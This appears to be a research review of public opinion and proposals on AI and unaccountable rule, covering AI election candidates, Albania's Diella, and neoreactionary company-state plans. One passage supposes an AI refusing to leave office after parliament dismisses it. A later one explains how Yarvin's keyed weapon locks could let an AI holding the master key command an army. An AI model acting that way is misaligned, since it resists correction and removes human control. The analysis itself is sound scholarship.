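Hardly any survey asks whether people would want to be able to remove an AI ruler. One reason is that most researchers are studying whether people trust AI or think it fair, which only requires describing who makes the decision. Dependence on AI is also hard to explain in a short question, because it develops over years without anyone announcing it.

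The question is also hard to word. If a pollster describes an AI "that nobody could ever switch off", the question sounds like a warning, and most people will probably say no. If the pollster doesn't mention whether the AI can be switched off, many people will presumably assume that somebody can do it.

The British experiment on control came closest to testing how much people value being able to stop using AI later, but we can't tell from its results. Some participants read that the state might become dependent on AI, but none read about a government that used AI and kept enough staff to manage without it. The other two drawbacks reduced trust about as much as dependence did, so participants may have been reacting to bad news in general.

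The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* concludes that people may welcome personal AI agents that act on their behalf if the conditions are "recoverable", meaning that human judgement, transparency and a way to seek redress remain. This suggests that people value being able to recover from an AI's decisions. But replacing a government is much harder than cancelling an agent that books the wrong train, and people may think less carefully about recovery when they have never had to imagine it.

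Less reassuringly, the Collective Intelligence Project found in its 2025 surveys that 28 per cent of people thought an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result. A parliament is one such authority, so this principle would let an AI stay after a parliament voted to dismiss it, if the AI calculated that the country would be better off keeping it. Few respondents can have had that in mind. Some may have pictured an AI sending an ambulance through a red light, and some people agree with almost any statement in a survey.

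A better test would describe the same AI with the same record to everyone and vary only parliament's ability to replace it. One group could read that parliament can dismiss the AI at any time and has officials ready to take over. A second could read that parliament can dismiss it but no longer has staff who could do the work, and a third that parliament has given up the right to dismiss it for 20 years. If support were much lower in the third group than in the second, people would be paying attention to the law but overlooking the loss of staff, which is the more likely way for a government to lose control by accident.

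## AI systems that stood for election or were given office

Since 2017, several people have asked voters to put an AI in office, and in 2025 the Albanian government gave an AI the title of minister. These cases show how voters and governments responded to actual proposals for AI rule rather than survey questions, although a human kept the legal power in every case.

### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

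The earliest projects never got an AI onto a ballot. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* starts with Evgeny Rodionov, a YouTuber who petitioned in 2017 to enter Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, in the 2018 presidential election. There is no sign that he ever submitted the candidacy. In New Zealand, the makers of a chatbot called SAM promised "true representation" of what people wanted, but the project stopped posting on social media in March 2018, long before the next general election.

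A month later, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a robot on the campaign posters. Matsuda promised that an AI would gather residents' opinions and turn them into policies that benefited the majority. Silvija Vuković writes in The Loop that Matsuda called human politicians corrupt and "stupid" and predicted that AI would make elections unnecessary by detecting everyone's political will in real time.

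Two British candidates also presented AI as a way to give citizens more say. Andrew Gray, a lawyer, stood in a 2023 by-election in northern England and promised to use Polis, a program that sorts large numbers of opinions, to find out what constituents wanted. In the general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion alongside an avatar called AI Steve. Residents could suggest policies to the avatar at any hour, a panel of local people would vote on them, and Endacott, if elected, would follow the panel's decisions in Parliament. He also chaired an AI company behind the avatar, so the campaign advertised the company's product.

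Victor Miller came closest to offering voters rule by AI. Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to carry out the decisions of VIC, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT and given city documents. OpenAI, a California company, shut down VIC during the campaign for breaking its rules on political uses. If Miller had already been mayor, OpenAI would have shut down the city's decision-maker without consulting anyone in Cheyenne.

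Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective registered in May 2022, was partly a work of art. Its figurehead was a chatbot, Leader Lars, which anyone could talk to on the messaging service Discord. The artists had trained it on the writings of fringe parties and hoped to represent Danes who don't vote. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to enter that year's general election but collected far fewer.

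The table shows how the four who reached a ballot did.

| Candidate | Election | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 9% |
| Andrew Gray | Selby and Ainsty by-election, 2023 | 99 | 0.3% |
| Victor Miller | Mayor of Cheyenne (primary), 2024 | 327 | 2.8% |
| Steve Endacott | Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | 179 | 0.3% |

The Japanese party Path to Rebirth won no seats in two elections in 2025, and its founder left. In September it announced that an AI would become its leader, with Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researches AI, as the nominal human head. This was easier than putting an AI on a ballot, because a party can largely choose its own leader. The AI's role was limited, however. The party said the AI would help decide matters such as how to share out resources and would not dictate its members' politics.

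### The law on non-human candidates

Election laws generally don't mention AI, but their rules on who may stand exclude it. A candidate for the British Parliament must be at least 18 and a citizen of Britain, Ireland or certain Commonwealth countries. A Japanese mayor must be a Japanese national aged 25 or over. Software has no nationality, so it can't qualify under either rule.

The Wyoming case came closest to a legal dispute. Miller wanted the name VIC on the ballot, but the state's top election official, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified voter can run for office and a chatbot can't register to vote. Local officials let Miller run as Victor Miller.

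The law therefore allows an AI to govern only through a human who wins the office and promises to follow its decisions. No court would enforce that promise. If Miller had been elected mayor, he could have ignored VIC from his first morning, or followed it on parking and overruled it on police pay. The politician could end the arrangement at any time, while voters would have to wait for the next election. People who support AI because they distrust politicians would still have to trust a politician to keep the promise.

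### What such small votes can tell us

In both of IE University's surveys, 31 per cent of British respondents supported a version of AI in national decision-making, yet Gray and Endacott each won about one vote in 300. These figures measure different things, because voting for an independent in a British constituency, unlike answering a survey, means not voting for a party with a chance of winning. Obscure independents often get less than 1 per cent whatever they promise.

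The systems were also weak. Someone who would accept an advanced AI as mayor might still reject a chatbot that one resident built on ChatGPT. Others may have liked the idea but not the candidate, or thought the campaign was a joke.

Matsuda's 9 per cent was a much higher share, but Tama had only three candidates. The other challenger, who had no robot, won about 4,500 votes, slightly more than Matsuda. Many of Matsuda's voters may simply have wanted a change of mayor.

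The results suggest that no large group of people wants AI rule enough to put it ahead of their usual party. If a tenth of voters in Brighton Pavilion had wanted it that much, and had considered AI Steve a reasonable version of it, Endacott would have won about 5,000 votes instead of 179. The results are weaker evidence about demand for unelected rule by a machine. Matsuda, Gray and Endacott all promised to listen to citizens more closely than ordinary politicians do, which the British and Dutch panel studies suggest is what distrustful people want. Only Miller offered to let a machine decide, and nobody ran the same campaign in Cheyenne without VIC for comparison.

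### How Albania's Diella became a minister

In March 2023 Romania's prime minister presented Ion, an "AI councillor" that would summarise what Romanians wanted, and talked to it live. According to Kayser-Bril, the conversation was staged. Ion's website stopped working in early 2025.

Albania gave an AI a place in its cabinet. Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it on models from OpenAI and Microsoft, as GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* explains. AKSHI also runs e-Albania and much of the state's other computing.

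On 11 September 2025, four months after winning an election, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named the AI system Diella as minister for public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work with public money. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama claimed Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He applied this argument for an incorruptible machine to an area where bribery is a familiar problem and the goal of getting good value is fairly uncontroversial.

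Five months after Diella was made a minister, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found that it was still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. It had addressed parliament on a large screen, but people may have written the speech. Its face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who agreed in December 2024 to lend them to the e-Albania assistant for a year. Bisha sued the government for €1 million, saying nobody had told her they would be used for a minister. The government denies misusing her face and voice.

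### Who holds the minister's powers

A decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella's virtual ministry. If the ministry does something unlawful, Rama has to answer for it.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with Diella. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its main reasoning was that using AI can't change who holds public powers or who answers for them, and that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace those powers (Epoka e Re, *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella*, 2026). In its full decision, published a month later, the court found that the disputed passages laid down no general rules and created no new ministry (Koha Jonë, *Gjykata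 Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

The opposition lost its case largely because the court did not regard Diella as legally a minister. A government that wanted an AI to award contracts on its own authority would presumably have to change the law first. Albania has kept a human in charge, and the arrangement is easy to revoke because Diella has been given so little power.

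### The planned path from tender to decision

In a tender, firms compete for a public contract by submitting bids. At a press conference in the first half of 2026, transcribed by the Albanian Government, Rama described how Diella would handle a tender. Experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, and the World Bank had raised no objections to them. The system would cover nearly the whole process, from studying the market to monitoring the finished contract. The table's middle column follows Rama's description, and the last column lists some openings that would remain.

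| Stage | Planned role for Diella | How people could still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to buy | Market research | An official requests something the public doesn't need |
| Setting the terms | Drafting specifications and calculating the maximum price | Whoever approves the draft adjusts it to suit one firm |
| Checking the firms | Collecting their records from more than 40 public registries | A clerk falsifies a record before the system reads it |
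| Bidding | Handling bids on screen | Firms fix prices together or frighten a rival away |
| Evaluation | Reviewing and comparing the bids | Someone with access changes the code, data or instructions |
| Award | Supplying information | The human commission that decides ignores it |
| Complaints | Keeping a record of every step | Someone threatens the firm that complained |
| Delivery | Monitoring the contract | An inspector approves work that nobody did |

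Some of this would make bribery harder. Firms now have to collect certificates to prove that they qualify, and Rama says officials can tamper with the paperwork. If the system takes the records straight from the registries, firms no longer have to hand their documents to an official who might want something in return. Rama said in another speech that many procurement failures come from a lack of expertise rather than corruption, and better drafting could help with those.

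The terms of the tender are harder to protect, because a program can apply them perfectly and still pick the winner an official wanted. Suppose a city is buying buses. Firm A bids €1 million and has delivered two similar orders, while Firm B bids €1.2 million and has delivered ten. On each criterion, the better firm gets all the points and the other gets a proportional share.

| Points available | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
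|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for price, 10 for experience | 90 + 2 = 92 | 75 + 10 = 85 | Firm A |
| 60 for price, 40 for experience | 60 + 8 = 68 | 50 + 40 = 90 | Firm B |

Both sets of weights are easy to defend. An official who knows roughly what each firm will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights, and the later calculations will look correct. Having Diella draft the terms would help only if nobody could influence or edit the draft.

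A program also cannot compare bids when there is only one. According to figures Rama presented, 23.5 per cent of Albanian contracts attract a single bidder, which is better than the European Union's average of 32.3 per cent. For those contracts, even the most impartial evaluator can only accept the bid or cancel the tender.

Kayser-Bril thinks Diella could make corruption easier, because insiders could alter its code or training data in favour of certain firms and leave no trace if outsiders can't examine it. Eric Schmidt raised a similar concern. Rama replied that every step would be open to audit, that anyone could have the process reviewed by hand, and that the final decision would stay with the "competent commission".

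This addresses the fear of a secret formula well, provided outsiders really get access. But it also weakens the original promise, because a commission that can reject Diella's advice can be bribed to do so. If the commission always accepts the advice, it gives no protection against tampering. With the audit trail, a corrupt commission would at least have to explain why it did not follow the advice.

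### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under investigation for rigging tenders. In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, reports that prosecutors accuse them of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, and authorities have ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. As of August 2026 the investigation was continuing and the case had not reached trial. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

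The alleged methods matter more for Diella than the sums. Prosecutors suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make the entrepreneur drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors believe such threats protected chosen firms even where a complaint could have changed the ranking of the bids. Even an AI that was immune to intimidation, as Rama had said Diella was, and evaluated every bid honestly would not have prevented this, because the alleged threats targeted a competitor outside the system.

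The case also shows why it matters who maintains an AI system. AKSHI manages Diella as well as public databases and procurement systems, so a corrupt group inside the agency might gain access to both the software and the records it reads. The government has since divided the agency's work between AKSHI and a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, which is meant to attract better engineers with higher pay. The company could act as a check on AKSHI, but only if each has the power to inspect the other's work.

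### Diella at the end of 2026

More than a year after the appointment, the system that would let Diella do its job does not exist. Rama said in one speech that the move to AI was at an advanced stage and that much of the work no longer involved humans. But *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 he announced the start of work on the new system. The tasks he mentioned for AI were analysing risks, preparing documents and keeping a virtual file on each firm. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella.

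The launch will probably come in autumn 2027. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency, gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year, although an October 2026 Abc News headline put the launch "within autumn".

It is therefore too early to tell from Albania whether an AI reduces corruption or whether citizens would accept its decisions, and it may be hard to tell even after the launch. The government has already moved tenders from ministries to a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, which Rama credits with much of the money saved. If prices fall further in 2028, the cause could be Diella, the new purchasing body or the deterrent effect of seeing officials put under house arrest. The government could isolate Diella's effect by introducing it in some randomly chosen purchasing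 categories a year before the others. For example, road repairs might go through Diella a year before school meals.

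## Plans to replace democracy with company-run states

A small group of writers, most of them from the technology industry, propose abolishing elected government, which Diella and the AI candidates left in place. They would run a state like a company and let unhappy residents move to another state. They offer people who doubt democracy a plan for replacing it, although they have a human ruler in mind.

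### Yarvin's complaint about democracy

Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer, started a blog in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. It became the main source of neoreaction, a movement that blames democracy itself for bad government. Yarvin thinks elected politicians have little real power. In his account, universities and the press decide which opinions are respectable, the civil service turns those opinions into policy, and voters approve. He calls the universities and the press "the Cathedral" because he thinks they do for a modern state what an official church did for a king. In his view, no one runs the Cathedral and voters cannot remove it.

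The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Yarvin's early arguments at length in *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025). One of them is that the Cathedral defeats the purpose of democracy. Voters are supposed to judge the state from outside, but if the state's own experts shape voters' opinions, the state can govern badly and persuade them that it is governing well. Yarvin thinks a secure autocrat would have no reason to shape opinion, because he rules by force and doesn't need anyone's approval.

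Few distrustful citizens seem to share this complaint. Yarvin objects more to officials than to politicians, whereas people in democracies have, on average, lost trust in parliaments but not in the civil service. Voters also follow universities less than the theory implies. British voters chose Brexit even though most British academics opposed it.

### How a Patchwork state would work

Yarvin (2008), in *Patchwork*, proposed replacing today's countries with at least tens of thousands of tiny ones, each owned by a company and run for profit. Residents would have no vote, but they could move if they didn't like their government.

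In Yarvin's example, anonymous shareholders would own San Francisco and hire a chief executive, called the Delegate, with total power over the city. A majority of shareholders could dismiss the Delegate at any time, but shareholders would not make management decisions. Yarvin would probably bar residents from owning shares, since they might vote themselves favours at the other owners' expense.

Each resident would sign a contract with the company and promise to behave. In return, the company would promise to protect them, compensate them for crime and let them leave with their family and property. The company would appoint the judge in any dispute, and the Delegate could suspend the contract. Yarvin accepts that residents could not enforce the contract, but he argues that the same is true in every state, because a constitution works only if the people who hold power choose to obey it.

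The company's incentive to keep its promises would be financial. Its revenue would come from a tax on land, which is worth more in a city where people want to live. Owners would assess their own property for tax but would have to sell it to anyone who offered that price. At a rate of 2 per cent, for example, someone who valued a €400,000 house at €200,000 would save €4,000 a year in tax but risk having to sell the house for half its worth.

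A company run for profit has no reason to look after people who cost more than they bring in. Yarvin writes that the new owners would sell the slums, forcing out the tenants, and he concedes that other states might not take these people. His solution is to keep them in permanent solitary confinement with a virtual world to live in. He often jokes, and the home page of his blog archive, *Unqualified Reservations*, carries a warning not to take everything in it literally. But he raises the problem himself, and nothing else in his design solves it.

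### Weapons that need a key

An ordinary company's chief executive can't keep the profits, because shareholders can go to court and the police will enforce the ruling. Alexander points out that a sovereign company has no court or police above it. The shareholders would need some other way to remove a Delegate who refused to leave.

Yarvin's answer is that no government weapon should fire without a valid digital code, and that the shareholders should control the master key from which all the codes derive. They would share the key by a method that cryptographers invented in the 1970s. Suppose that any two of three shareholders should be able to use the key, but none of them alone, and that the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as:

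*y* = 7 + 3*x*

It then gives each shareholder one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). The first two shareholders can compare points and see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it must be at 7 one step before it reaches 10. A single shareholder can't work this out, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers, and they use curves instead of lines when more than two people have to agree.

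The shareholders would have to renew the Delegate's authority regularly. The Delegate would authorise the officers, who would authorise those below them, down to each gun. If the Delegate rebelled, a majority of shareholders could transfer the authority to someone else, and the rebels' weapons would stop working. Yarvin expected the shareholders to need a few days to regain control.

In the comments under Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009), a reader called Devin Finbarr attacked this scheme and Yarvin defended it. Finbarr asked what would stop the army from buying weapons without locks, and who would control the software that connects the locks to the shareholders. He also thought soldiers would have little reason to protect rich strangers who took all the profits, and suggested giving 30 per cent of the shares to soldiers and their families.

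Yarvin replied that secretly buying weapons would take hundreds or thousands of conspirators, any of whom could expect a greater reward for exposing the plot than for joining it. He added that armies in democracies mostly obey civilians without any locks, so locks could only make a coup less likely. He liked the idea of initially giving soldiers shares, but wanted investors to be able to buy them later. He admitted that cryptography could preserve a stable regime but not create one.

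He did not say who would control the software, which is the harder question. Whoever writes the updates for the locks could add a second key, so the shareholders would have to trust that person, much as a king has to trust a general. *Checked Power* (2016) argues that company rule would be good if the locks worked, but doubts that they would and prefers something closer to an old family monarchy.

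### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this debate in 1970. People who dislike how an organisation treats them can use "voice" (voting, complaining or campaigning) or "exit" (leaving). *Exit, Voice, and Empire* (2014) explains that exit is attractive because it is quick and peaceful, and doesn't require winning an argument or building a coalition first.

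Hirschman, who was interested in how organisations recover from their failures, did not think exit could replace voice. Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, stresses that he saw the two as affecting each other. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. Those who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. A badly run city could likewise lose its most capable critics and keep the residents least able to resist.

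The threat of exit also protects people less the more it would cost them to move. Suppose moving would cost a family €30,000 in fees, lost earnings and a worse job, and they expect to live in the city for another ten years. The owner could make them almost €3,000 a year worse off than they would be elsewhere before they would gain by leaving. For a single programmer who can work anywhere and would lose only €5,000 by moving, the limit over the same period is €500 a year.

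Some drawbacks of moving can't be measured in money. An Econlib author who prefers leaving a government to trying to change it admits that even moving from Maryland to Virginia would be a mistake for him, because his wife looks after her mother in Baltimore. He would rather see competing governments open branches near people's homes, as shops do. People would then not have to move, but two governments on the same street would need a way to settle disputes between their customers.

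Yarvin relies mainly on the company's reputation to protect residents who can't easily leave. He argues that a state that broke its promises would frighten off newcomers, and that one that closed its borders would become like North Korea, which is worth far less than South Korea. This is a good argument for a city that depends on tourists and skilled workers, but it is much weaker for a state that depends on an oil field, because the owner would lose little if the residents were miserable. It also assumes that rulers care only about money, although North Korea's have kept their border closed for decades at enormous cost to the country.

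Carson, in *Exit and Voice*, makes a more basic objection from the anarchist left. Some things, such as a workplace or a local power grid, need a single policy wherever people live. If the people who depend on them have no say, the owner decides, and the others can only submit or leave. Carson wants people to have both exit (the freedom to leave) and voice (a say in decisions). Yarvin would answer that voice leads to factions and bribery, but giving up all voice to avoid them is a large sacrifice.

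### Thiel's escape from politics

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, gave the best-known statement of this disillusionment in his 2009 Cato Unbound essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote. By freedom he meant mainly free markets and low taxes, and he had concluded that voters would never choose them. He blamed this partly on the growing number of welfare recipients and on women's suffrage. He later wrote that no group should lose the vote, but that he had little hope that voting would make things better.

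Thiel's complaint is about the public, so someone who distrusts politicians for ignoring ordinary people could agree with his famous sentence but be appalled by his reasons for it.

He wanted libertarians to escape from politics through technology and didn't propose a new constitution. He considered three places they could go. The internet was available but might offer only an imaginary escape, and space was out of reach until at least the second half of the century. Floating cities, or seasteads, seemed realistic enough to support.

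Thiel later went back to politics. Chait (2016) notes in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* that Thiel spoke for Donald Trump at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel said that libertarians were "permanently fringe" and never threatened anybody. This is telling from a leading advocate of exit, since someone who could really leave would have less need to win elections.

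### From an online community to a country

Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, describes a more gradual escape in *The Network State* (2022). He argues that people have lost faith in the state as they once lost faith in God, and that online networks can take its place. His plan has roughly these steps:

1. A founder gathers an online community around a moral idea that its members think the wider world has got wrong, such as the belief that sugar is a poison.
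2. The members learn to act together, for example by negotiating as a group or helping one another find work.
3. They meet in person and build an economy on a cryptocurrency.
4. They pool money to buy flats, houses and eventually whole neighbourhoods in different countries, and link them online.
5. They publish a census of their population, income and land that anyone can check.
6. When the numbers are large enough, they persuade an existing government to recognise them as a state.

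The early steps are much easier than the last. Clubs and churches already own buildings in many countries without being considered states. In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in a half-empty development in Malaysia. Its members live and study together, but the school is subject to Malaysian law.

Srinivasan's founder has less power than Yarvin's Delegate, at least at first, because members join by choice and the host country's courts still protect them. Recognition as a state would remove that protection, and members would then depend on the terms they accepted when they joined and on their freedom to leave.

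Srinivasan thinks encryption protects a network from governments, because police can't seize digital money without its key. *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022* (2022) disputes this kind of claim because blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies, run on large computers in known places, and many people use them through companies with offices. The American government could learn what the users of one popular digital wallet own by threatening its maker in New York.

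Grimmelmann, a legal scholar, doubts that such communities would stay free of officials. He compares bureaucracy to the crab's body shape, which many unrelated animals have evolved because it works. An online country that had to decide who belonged, settle disputes and collect dues would probably end up hiring officials.

### Próspera and the freedom cities

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the nearest thing to a company-run city. An American company founded it under a 2013 law that let investors set up zones with their own taxes, regulations and courts for civil disputes. Its backers include Pronomos Capital, a fund that Thiel helped to finance. Residents sign an agreement with the zone, as in Patchwork, but they and landowners also elect five of the nine members of its governing council. The company appoints the other four and can block any decision, since decisions need a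 two-thirds majority.

Próspera's main trouble has been with the Honduran state. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the company demanded nearly $11 billion in compensation through international arbitration. In 2024 the country's supreme court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera kept operating, citing a guarantee that its rules would last for decades. Its prospects improved in January 2026, when Nasry Asfura became president, because his National Party had created the zones, but his taking office did not overturn the court's ruling.

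Próspera's owners have no army, so the danger that a company might turn its weapons on residents has not arisen there. But leaving is hard for owners too, because they can't take the town with them. When Honduran voters elected a hostile government, the company stayed and turned to an outside tribunal. A sovereign company would have no such higher authority to appeal to.

In the United States, Trump proposed a contest in 2023 to design up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. In 2025 a group linked to Próspera lobbied for a law that would exempt such cities from many federal regulations. At the end of 2026 the cities were still a proposal. They would remain under the US Constitution and American police, so even a successful one would test lighter regulation more than rule by owners.

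### Yarvin's later plan for a monarchy

In his early writing, Yarvin rejected any attempt to win power through politics. He told followers not to campaign, protest or even try to change public opinion, because he thought a movement that sought votes would turn into right-wing populism and might end with another Hitler.

By December 2021 he had a different plan. In *Monarchism and fascism today*, a lecture he gave in a Los Angeles park, he proposed that a charismatic leader should win an election with the help of a mass movement and then take absolute power as king. The movement's supporters would use their democratic power "only once—to give it away", and the movement would dissolve. Anonymous trustees, unknown even to the king, could replace him by majority vote and would choose their own successors.

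Yarvin kept the locks on the weapons but dropped much of what was supposed to restrain the ruler. The trustees own no shares, so they don't lose money if the country declines. The new plan also has one large monarchy instead of thousands of small competing ones, which makes leaving much harder. The first king would choose the first trustees, and Yarvin doesn't explain why a king who already commanded the army would appoint people who could dismiss him.

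Voters would be delegating power irrevocably, and Yarvin says so openly. Anyone who backed the plan after hearing the lecture would knowingly support a human ruler whom the public could not remove. He hopes to benefit from apathy, since people who don't care about politics won't miss it. König's survey gives this some support, because Germans who were happy to leave politics to professionals were more open than others to replacing politicians with an AI.

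Alexander accuses Yarvin of abandoning his principles to support Trump. He lists 16 conditions that Yarvin's early blog set for a safe autocracy, such as a board that can dismiss the ruler, and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them. In the lecture, given before Trump's second term, Yarvin defends his movement by arguing that a fascist party stays in power and persecutes outsiders, while his movement would disappear once it had won. But he used to say that people who seek power become attached to it, and he doesn't explain why the members of his movement would be different.

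### Where AI comes in

None of these proposals puts an AI in charge. Yarvin insists in *Patchwork* that final authority always rests with one or more people, never with a rule or procedure. He has elsewhere dismissed the fear that a superintelligent machine could seize power. Srinivasan's communities need a recognised founder. Thiel warned in 2009 against believing that technology has a will of its own, and wrote that the fate of the world might depend on a single person. In 2018 he called AI "communist", meaning that it helps central authorities control people. The exception is Nick Land, a philosopher associated with neoreaction, who welcomes the rise of machine power.

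Yarvin sees AI as a way to rule without people's cooperation. Kings have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to shoot. He told Finbarr that "technology obviates loyalty", and in the lecture he takes this idea to its extreme by imagining an army of drones that only the king can command. He was trying to be funny, but the drones, like the locks, would free the ruler from relying on soldiers' loyalty.

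Automation would weaken two of Yarvin's safeguards, however. The first was that a plot would need too many people to stay secret. If each of 300 conspirators had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot would have a 5 per cent chance of staying secret (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If ten engineers maintained the software for the whole army, a plot among them would have about a 90 per cent chance at the same individual risk. The second safeguard was that residents are valuable. Yarvin wrote that the Delegate would exterminate the population if that were profitable, but said it wouldn't be, since happy people work and pay. If machines did most of the work, residents' threats to leave would worry the owner much less.

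The design would also work with an AI as ruler. A lock on a weapon checks the code, not who sent it, so an AI that obtained the master key would command the army just as a king would. Yarvin doesn't propose this, but his design removes the main obstacle to it, the need for soldiers and officials to agree to obey a machine.

Academic critics of these projects worry more about the people behind them. Cohen (2025) groups the pursuit of artificial general intelligence with space colonies as projects through which "tech oligarchs" hope to define a future that they alone determine. In *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, Smith and Burrows (2021) see seasteads and Urbit, a computing project that Yarvin founded, as expressing a wish to turn states into companies. Much of this programme exists only on paper, and Smith and Burrows think Urbit may never succeed.

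### How many people want this

No major poll seems to have asked people whether shareholders should own their country. In Pew's 2023 survey, a quarter of Americans favoured a strong, unchecked leader, but this is a poor measure of support for company-run states, because most of them have probably never heard of Yarvin and many would expect to be able to vote the leader out. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe are unusually keen on giving power to business, military and religious leaders, but they also want ordinary citizens to have more say, while these writers would take that say away.

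There are probably very few committed believers, and their influence comes from who they are. Persuasion's *The Red-Pill Pusher* describes how Yarvin rose from obscurity and gained prominent admirers on the American right in less than a decade. His later plan wouldn't need many converts among the public either. People could vote for the leader because of prices or immigration without knowing that the election would be the last.

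## Public distrust of AI and the companies that make it

Most of the writers who want company-run states come from the technology industry, and Americans trust that industry's leaders about as little as they trust politicians. In November 2026 the Pew Research Center asked people how confident they were that various groups would act in the public's best interest. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 33 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology company leaders, 32 per cent in elected officials and 71 per cent in the police. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, writes on Pew's website that tech leaders scored lower than the other groups. Elected officials actually scored a point lower, but that difference is within the 2.6-point margin of error, so the two groups are effectively tied for last place.

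About two thirds of adults lacked confidence in tech leaders, and about two thirds lacked confidence in elected officials, so at least about 35 per cent lacked confidence in both (67 + 68 − 100). These people might see an AI ruler built by a technology company as replacing one distrusted elite with another.

Pew asked about technology companies in general, but people seem to have similar suspicions about AI. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 65 per cent of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Axios (2026) quotes John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, as saying that Americans are dividing over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy". Some of the companies that make AI have also long angered the public. Meta, for example, makes AI models and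 runs Facebook, and *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of Americans think social media companies have too much power and influence in politics.

### Fear of AI and opinions of the people who run it

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the poll is good evidence of what Americans think about the pace of AI. It is less clear evidence of what they think about AI rule, since someone could want developers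 to slow down and still welcome an AI government once the technology was ready.

In another poll that month, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined for them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Because the question about building it specified companies, the 58 per cent could include people who would accept superintelligence from a different builder as well as people who fear it.

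Young adults are no more trusting. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent figures in the industry to act responsibly on AI. All the respondents were between 18 and 34, according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026). A majority distrusted each of the nine, from 65 per cent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 per cent for Alex Karp of Palantir.

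These numbers probably overstate hostility. About 75 per cent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, more than the 70 per cent who distrusted Elon Musk, though Musk is far more famous and has made many more enemies. The answers about Nadella add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that people who had never heard of an executive still had to choose between "trust" and "don't trust". They could sensibly choose "don't trust" without expecting the executive to do harm.

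British opinion is also negative, but milder than the headlines suggest. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

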